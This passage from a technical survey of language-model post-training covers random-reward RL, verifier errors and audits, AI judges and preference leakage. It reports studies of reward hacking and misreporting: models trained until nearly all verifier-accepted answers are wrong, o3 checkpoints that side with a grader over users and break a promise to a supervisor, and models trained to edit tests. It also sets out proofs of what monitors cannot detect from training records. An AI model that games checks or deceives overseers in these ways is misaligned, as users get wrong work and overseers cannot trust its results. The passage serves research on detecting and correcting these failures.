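The experiment also can't show why the later checkpoint responded more. Mid-training changed the data mixture, the amount of school mathematics in it and the learning-rate schedule, and any of these could be the cause.

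Mao and colleagues replaced the problems in the training prompts with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every evaluation stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

The best run is again misleading. With the instruction, accuracy fell by 3 points on average, and 8 of the 32 runs ended at 5 per cent or below, while 4 gained more than 10 points. The instruction clearly made the model change more, in both directions. Random rewards on real questions were no safer, lowering accuracy in 25 of 32 runs. Prompts can matter for Qwen too. Mao and colleagues cite work by Donovan Clay and others in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but did little for its MATH score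 when the prompts were general chat.

### Reachability and the lucky seed

Mao and colleagues use these results to argue for measuring *reachability*, or how well a model could perform after further training of a specified kind. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B, they define it as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E[J(A_B(θ₀))].

A is a training procedure from an allowed set, J is the score on the task after training, and E averages over random differences between runs. The supremum (sup) is the highest average score that the allowed procedures can reach or approach. If the allowed procedures never use information about correctness, the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how much the model could improve without it.

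A model's current score can be a poor guide to reachability. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both solved 3.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other 55. The researchers describe three stages of development:

- An early checkpoint was *dormant*, gaining less than a point on average from either correct or random rewards.
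- By the end of pretraining, the model was *receptive*. It gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones.
- Early in mid-training, it became *autodidactic*, or self-taught, gaining 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain.

The last stage is unstable. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Reachability also describes the result more than it explains it. Saying that a model improved because the improvement was within reach leaves open what training changed. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already work out.

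Many of their charts show the best run at each checkpoint. They say that choosing that run by its accuracy puts correctness information back into the experiment, but only a limited amount. Picking one of N finished runs conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight adds at most three bits. Also choosing the best of six evaluations within each run would raise the limit to log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits.

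The limit restricts information but not improvement, because, as Mao and colleagues point out, a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. In one condition of the 55-run study, the five final scores were 1.5, 0.5, 76.5, 6.0 and 85.5 per cent. Choosing the best takes under 2.4 bits and gives a gain of 69.5 points, compared with an average gain of 13.8. The limit also leaves out earlier choices, and the researchers had picked some of their settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. The average over all runs is therefore the better measure of what random rewards do, and the definition of reachability also requires it.

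### Self-training without prompts or rewards

Training with random rewards still uses a set of mathematics questions. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the questions as well. They prompted base models with only the token that marks the beginning of a text, then fine-tuned them on about 5 million tokens of the generated text, without a reward or teacher.

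Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Some gains lasted, but the largest improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared early and then faded towards zero. Training on ordinary text from a public collection didn't produce the same gains in mathematics and code. Llama-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, and got worse at code.

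The source of the text mattered more than its apparent quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, then from that of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. It learned less from the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often made it worse. Qwen's text was no better for Llama than Llama's own, so it wasn't simply better text. The probability the student assigned to the text didn't predict whether training on it would help, either. At the highest sampling temperature, the average loss per token was 9.10 on Qwen's text and 9.01 on Llama's, yet only Qwen's text improved the student's reasoning.

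Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training brings out abilities a model already has, provided that the text suits the student. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether updates from suitable text point in a useful direction, so this condition remains a hypothesis.

Training a model on its own unselected samples should leave it unchanged on average, but this procedure differs from that case because the researchers made 40 passes over the same text, discarded samples that overlapped with the benchmarks, and sampled at temperatures of 0.75 and 1.25 as well as 1. Training on samples drawn at 1.25 should make a model less confident, while clipping tends to make it more confident. If both can improve Qwen, sharpening the model's existing preferences is unlikely to be the common cause.

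The text was also very improbable under the student model. If the loss of 9.1 is in the usual natural-logarithm units, the student gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 9,000. Such text seems unlikely to have served as practice in reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the model improves by rehearsing memorised training text. They used Pythia models, whose pretraining data are public. In the clearest case, the number of passages that Pythia-6.9B could recite word for word fell from about 540 to 34, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, rose by about 2.5 points. This is good evidence against rehearsal in Pythia, but the gains that most need explaining were Qwen's in mathematics and code.

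### Old abilities or new ones

Shao and colleagues take their results as support for the view that reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of open research, mostly draws out abilities that a model already has. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

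pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models solved a wider range of problems when given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set, and training raises this to 90 per cent for half of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of them on average and the base model 5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves practically all of them and the trained model only half.

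One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained model kept its advantage even with many attempts.

Others argue that the training was too short or the tasks unsuitable. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer and found that it could solve some tasks that its base model could not, regardless of the number of attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model simple operations on text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to solve problems that combined more operations than those it had practised on. Clay and colleagues (2026) found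 that rewarding partial progress could teach a model tasks that it had failed to learn when rewarded only for the final answer.

These replies show that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is not a general limit. They don't fully settle the dispute, partly because "new" has no agreed meaning. In a trivial sense, no solution is new to a model that gives every solution some probability. Someone who counts a combination of old skills as an old skill would not accept Yuan and colleagues' result as a counterexample. A more useful question is how many attempts the base model would need to find a solution. If it needs 20, training has mainly made the model more reliable, but if it needs a trillion, calling the ability "already there" explains very little.

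A model can sometimes improve a great deal under random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. An improvement under correct rewards therefore does not by itself show that the model learned from the answers. A model may still learn more from correct rewards. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, they produced a gain 75 points larger than random rewards did.

Frontier models now solve problems much too hard for any model in these experiments, so the limits of small models after a few hundred updates are weak evidence about what the whole development process can achieve. But developers have improved pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together, so one can't tell from the finished models' performance which stage produced the new abilities.

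## What the record of an automatic checker cannot reveal

Rewards for correct answers are only as reliable as the verifier that checks them. A test suite can omit the inputs on which a program fails. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker, given repeated attempts, found a patch already known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model trained against such tests may learn to write such patches while its pass rate rises. Besides the pass rate, its developers could record every response and verdict. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how much developers could learn from a complete record.

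### How accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups. Correct responses (G) do the intended task and pass the verifier, accepted errors (H, for "hacks") pass without doing the task, and rejected responses (N) fail. In their model, the verifier never rejects a correct response. If p_G and p_H are the probabilities that the policy writes a response from G or H, the acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and errors make up a share q = p_H/p of the accepted responses.

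Training raises p, the share of responses the checker accepts, whatever happens to q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If p rises from 60 to 80 per cent and q rises from 20 to 30 per cent, correct responses increase from 48 to 56 per cent of everything the model writes. If q rises to 45 per cent instead, they fall to 44 per cent.

To find out which way q moves, it is easiest to follow the log-odds z = log(p_H/p_G). Let s_G = ∇ log p_G be the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of correct responses as a group, and define s_H and s_N in the same way. If training follows the exact gradient of p, then

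dz/dt = (s_H − s_G) · ∇p.

The dot product is positive when the two directions broadly agree. Each accepted group contributes to ∇p in proportion to its probability, and raising acceptance is the same as lowering rejection. Together these facts give

∇p = p(1 − p) [(1 − q) s_G + q s_H − s_N],

and substituting this into the first equation gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖²].

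The first term in the brackets is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if correct solutions tend to be longer than rejected ones and accepted errors are longer still, because a model that learns to write longer responses would also become more likely to produce accepted errors. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the same change favours correct responses over accepted errors.

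The other term, *hack bias*, is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. In the simplest case, the model chooses among three responses, one from each group, with a separate adjustable score for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows whenever errors make up more than half of the accepted responses. In that case, the verifier still rewards both accepted responses equally, but the model writes the error more often and so reinforces it more often. Imitating a fixed dataset would pull q towards the share of errors in that dataset, whereas with on-policy sampling the share in the data rises along with the share in the model. This growth need not continue, because the directions change as the model changes.

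The rejected responses also affect correctness. In one simulation, Moya and colleagues varied only the features of the rejected responses. The accepted responses stayed the same, with errors making up 30 per cent of them at the start, and hack bias began at 1.2 each time. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. With leakage of −1, it rose for longer before falling, and with leakage of −3, it rose throughout.

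They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair but at least one error before it, so the model could pass by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Twenty rounds of GRPO then raised the share of test answers the verifier accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, but reduced the share that were correct from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

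Errors that the checker accepted already outnumbered correct responses before GRPO began, both here and with a second starting mixture. So the experiment shows that training can amplify a common error, but not how often the model would discover a rare one during training.

### Two worlds with the same record

Moya and colleagues let the record include every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients throughout training. They prove three limits on what anyone can guarantee from it. All three proofs compare the same training run in two hypothetical worlds that differ only in which accepted responses are correct. In both worlds, training starts from the same weights and uses the same random draws, so the model writes the same first response. The verifier gives the same verdict, which leads to the same update and the same next response. The two records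 are therefore identical, however long training lasts.

**Detection** means finding out whether any accepted responses are wrong. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other, but the record has the same distribution in both. A monitor that uses only the record then raises the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

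**Identification** here means working out whether a particular accepted response is correct. Knowing that errors exist doesn't help, because the two worlds can both contain errors while every accepted response that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Any guess about a response is then right in exactly one world, so the monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one is 50 per cent or more.

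**Selective control** means making accepted errors less common without making correct responses less common. If the labels are swapped between two worlds, an update that reduces errors in one reduces correct responses in the other. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model isn't selective either, because it limits how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards errors. If the policy has become more accurate than the reference, the penalty can pull it back towards the reference's errors.

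The proofs are short and depend heavily on the assumption that nobody uses outside information. The possible worlds include absurd ones, such as one where a copied hint is the right answer to the digit task and a correct replacement is wrong. Anyone who understands the rule can rule out that world after reading one response. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can remove the obstacle. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore catch many errors, but only because it uses information about the task that the verdicts do not contain. If the monitor is a language model, its own errors as a judge are also part of the problem.

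The growth equation is exact only for tiny steps along the true gradient, whereas the three limits hold for any training procedure that uses only the record. Both assume a fixed verifier. If developers add tests partway through training, acceptance can change even if the model doesn't, and the growth equation doesn't cover that. The new tests may also expose some accepted errors, which is the kind of outside information the proofs exclude.

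The assumption that verifiers never reject correct responses is often false. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 per cent were correct, and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. The three limits still hold, since allowing such mistakes only adds to the possible worlds. However, a fall in accepted errors at a constant acceptance rate no longer guarantees that the model is writing more correct responses overall, because it may also be writing fewer of the correct responses that the verifier rejects.

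### What an audit adds

Developers who can't determine correctness exactly may still be able to narrow the possibilities. The economist Charles Manski developed *partial identification* for problems of this kind. Researchers report every answer compatible with the data and the assumptions they are prepared to defend, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to rewards.

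If a verifier accepts 80 per cent of a model's responses and never rejects a correct one, the share of responses that are actually correct could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. More verdicts would not narrow this range. A developer who assumes that at least half of the accepted responses are correct can narrow it to between 40 and 80 per cent, but the narrower range holds only if that assumption is true.

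An audit can replace that assumption with evidence. Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen accepted responses and find 30 wrong. About 85 per cent of accepted responses are then correct, so overall correctness is about 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent. The standard error of the 85 per cent figure is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 80 to 90 per cent of accepted responses, or 64 to 72 per cent of all responses.

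If the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, the 20 per cent it rejected could add between 0 and 20 points to this estimate. Auditing some of them would narrow that range as well. If 38.5 per cent were correct, as in the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, overall correctness would be about 76 per cent instead of 68.

The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the audited responses. Further training may change the share of accepted responses that are wrong, much as a change in economic policy altered the relations in Lucas's critique. If training raises acceptance to 95 per cent, multiplying by the old 85 per cent gives 81 per cent correctness only on the assumption that this share has stayed the same. Without that assumption, correctness could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent.

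An old audit can be badly misleading, as the digit task shows. Before GRPO, about 44 per cent of accepted responses were correct. Applying that figure to the final acceptance rate would predict that about 44 per cent of responses were correct, but only 2.2 per cent were.

Verifiers can also become less reliable as the models they check improve. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which worked without reference answers, went from rejecting 68 per cent of wrong responses to 17 per cent as the model got stronger. Reweighting an old audit to match the new model won't reveal errors that the old model almost never made.

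### Training on the audits

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training while it is under way. From the audited responses, they estimate ∇p_H, the direction that makes accepted errors more common, and push the weights the other way. By itself, this push can also make correct responses less common, because the same weights produce both. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate:

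u = −λ [∇p_H − ((∇p · ∇p_H)/‖∇p‖²) ∇p].

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, which they call *projected audit correction*. Since u is perpendicular to ∇p, a small step along u leaves acceptance unchanged, and any probability removed from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors.

Auditors can estimate ∇p_H without checking every response. If they check a random quarter of the accepted ones and count each error they find four times, the estimate is right on average. This requires every accepted response to have some chance of an audit, a condition called overlap.

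The table shows results on the digit task after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs per method. The "simple" correction leaves out the projection.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
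| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with simple correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The audits made a very large difference. The projection's main benefit was speed, and it had little effect on the final scores. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 per cent with the projection and 65.6 per cent without it.

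Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Each run produced only 320 responses, so even this meant checking more than a fifth of everything the model wrote. Few developers could afford expert audits at that rate in a run with millions of rollouts. If they audited one accepted response in a thousand, the estimate would still be right on average, but each error found would count a thousand times, and individual updates could be very noisy. The audits here were also free of mistakes, and the model had already seen correct solutions during fine-tuning. The experiment shows that correctness labels can reverse the growth of accepted errors under these conditions, but not how many labels a large model would need on a hard task.

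### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

As long as the grader rewards what users want, even a perfect audit of every response can't show whether a model is trying to do what its users want or what its grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically and give correct answers, so correctness labels can't distinguish them.

Long before language models, researchers met a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. In an extreme example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it can always explain what was observed. Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by preferring rewards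 under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the preference comes from the researchers rather than the data.

Other ambiguities are less trivial. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task. If it instead gets 4 points for reaching the halfway stage, 6 for going on to finish and −4 for turning back, its best course of action is the same (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Skalse and colleagues catalogue changes of this sort and give a test for whether they matter. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the thing one wants to know. The data are sufficient if

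f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. If one only wants to know the best policy in the same setting, the halfway payments do no harm. By contrast, doing the task and pleasing the grader can produce the same training data but different behaviour when the grader makes a mistake or is absent.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that combining behaviour from several tasks can narrow the range of possible rewards. For the problem of the grader, the useful tasks are those in which the grader rewards something other than what users want.

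### Giving a model contrasting beliefs

The simplest way to create such a setting is to describe it in the prompt. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasons about the grader and answers 4. But a capable model may recognise a prompt like this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

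In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what the model has learned about its grader before testing it. They fine-tune it on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that present a false claim as true. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information, so the model being tested can't simply copy the behaviour.

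At first, they changed only one party's preference at a time. This failed even on models they had trained to please a particular party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

The contrastive method puts two parties in direct conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

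gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training against each of the other three parties. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing the documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

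Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
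|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't show that they made it dishonest. The rate fell to 9 per cent when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty in this test therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

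Two checks suggest the method measures what it is meant to. In models trained to please a known party, it mostly identified that party, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python tasks from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had independently judged the weaker reward-seeker, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

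The rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model is hard to interpret. The attempted replication on Olmo 3, for instance, may have found no effect either because Olmo 3 is not a reward-seeker or because it did not come to believe the false claims. More capable models might also notice that someone has implanted a false belief.

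The method also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model might treat approval as its final goal, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Either motive would produce a positive gap while the model expects oversight. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test a model that has learned that its grader can no longer affect anything else the model might care about.

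## Synthetic preference data and AI judges

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers often have an AI judge compare two responses and then train the model on the judge's choices. The judge may choose a response because it is better, because it is longer, or because it sounds like the judge's own writing, and a developer who sees only the choices cannot always tell why.

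### How developers make pairs

*DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by where the responses and labels come from. Developers can sample both responses in a pair from one model or from different models. A reward model or judge can pick the better response, or the developers can count the stronger model's response as better.

In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels about harmlessness with the choices of a model guided by written principles. In Meta's 2024 work on self-rewarding models, a single model wrote responses, scored them and trained on the resulting preference pairs, and the updated model repeated the process in the next round.

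Current open recipes mix several methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruction model had three parts. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

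### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard model of preferences, in which only the difference between two responses' rewards matters, is called the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the reward, the probability that the judge picks response A over response B is

P(A over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Developers can fit a reward model to the labels and then use reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two steps. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model π_ref. Liu and colleagues give the policy that achieves this:

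π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that needs no separate reward model. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it is

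−log σ(β log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)]).

A small β allows large changes. If a judge picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, the rewards for A and B differ by about 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training usually stops long before that point, but mild preferences can still change a model substantially.

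The labels identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. They give no direct information about kinds of response that are missing from the pairs, or about qualities that both responses always share. If every response is polite, we can't learn from the labels how much weight the judge gives politeness. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists the ability to use responses from any model as an advantage of DPO, but the choice of those models determines which differences can be learned from the labels.

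### Accuracy or length

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, each with one response that is more accurate than the other. In 900 pairs the accurate response is also longer, and the judge picks it 95 per cent of the time. In the other 100 the accurate response is shorter, and the judge picks it 60 per cent of the time. A logistic model can estimate how much each feature matters, with accuracy and length each coded +1 for the response they favour and −1 for the other. The log-odds of picking the accurate response are

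- w_accuracy + w_length = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 when it is longer
- w_accuracy − w_length = log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 when it is shorter.

The weights are therefore about 1.67 for accuracy and 1.27 for length.

The 900 pairs alone would determine only the sum of the weights, so they fit a judge that scores only on accuracy exactly as well as one that scores only on length. Only the 100 discordant pairs distinguish the two, and their small number limits how precisely the weights can be estimated. Each weight has a standard error of about 0.13, and adding unlimited pairs like the 900 would reduce it only to about 0.10.

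The estimates also assume that the two effects are additive. These data can't test that assumption, because two weights can always match two percentages exactly. The model predicts that the judge will pick the longer of two equally accurate responses 78 per cent of the time, but the data contain no such pairs.

A judge's overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. This judge picks the accurate response in 915 pairs, and a rule that always picks the longer response would do so in 900. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three real judges were biased towards length but another, Skywork, was not, and warns that a single figure for agreement with people can hide such differences.

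Preference training can teach a model to write longer or shorter answers, depending on which the preferred responses tend to be. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the more factual responses tended to be shorter because they left out false statements, and DPO taught the model to write much shorter answers. The researchers therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10 per cent. This stops length from predicting the label, but other features that accompany accuracy can still predict it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for such biases directly by changing an irrelevant attribute of a response while trying to keep its quality the same, using 500 pairs for each type of bias.

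### Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge that picks its own response may be biased, or its response may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by subtracting a "gold" judgment of quality from the score a judge gives its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a further control is necessary. A model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the solution, and so may choose its own wrong answer without being biased towards its own work.

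One test of self-preference used cases where the judge's own response was worse than a reference model's. The judge compared the two, then compared the same reference response with another model's bad response. Only the extra votes for its own response counted as self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0 per cent of the vote, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on one set of news summaries, giving its own inferior summaries 22.8 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

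Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Despite this low average, there were clear cases of bias, especially among the larger Qwen models. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which response was better, so those results depend on the accuracy of their judgments.

Telling an LLM judge who wrote something can itself bias its ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models rate selections on a task without right answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selections they were rating. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

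A self-rewarding model writes both of the responses it compares, so a general bias toward its own text can't favour either one. Its mistaken beliefs can still skew the comparison, because it may prefer whichever response repeats them.

### Preference leakage

A text keeps its author's style even when the author's name is removed, and a model trained on another model's writing can pick up that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour student models trained on the judges' own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students against one another.

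The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings of that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 per cent. The average is 50, and 60 is 20 per cent above it. Gemini's rating of its own student is also 20 per cent above the average, so the score is 20 per cent.

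With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The score uses no ground truth, so it cannot show that any judge was wrong. Each student might be better by the standards of its own generator, and GPT-4o and Llama may have similar standards.

Further tests suggest that style matters a great deal. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges were close to chance at recognising their students' responses, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognising them. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' responses apart was 82.4 per cent accurate.

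Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's errors favoured the student over its rivals by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while asking the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. The gap is better evidence of unearned credit than the leakage score. An unrelated judge should still rate the same pairs, because GPT-4's errors might favour Vicuna for a reason many judges share, such as response length.

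Leakage was weaker when the judge and generator were less closely related.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

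The score was also only 5.2 per cent when the students learned through DPO. In those runs the generators only chose between responses, so the students had no text written by the generators to imitate. Because the generators' role changed along with the training method, the result doesn't show that DPO itself protects against leakage.

### Learning from the difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on preference pairs in which even the better response is no better than its own work, because it learns from the difference, or delta, between the two responses. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count.

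| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model towards three headings, while the comparison sent it far beyond anything in the data.

The DPO formula helps to explain this. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Blank and colleagues point out that the reward that best explains the labels is then log[p_C(y | x)/p_R(y | x)], the log of the ratio between the probabilities that C and R give the response. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

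π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [p_C(y | x)/p_R(y | x)]^(1/β).

If C uses bullet points in 60 per cent of its responses, R uses them in 50 per cent, and they otherwise write alike, C's odds of using them are 1.5 times R's. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the learner's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A learner that started out using bullet points half the time would end up using them 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of the chosen responses have none.

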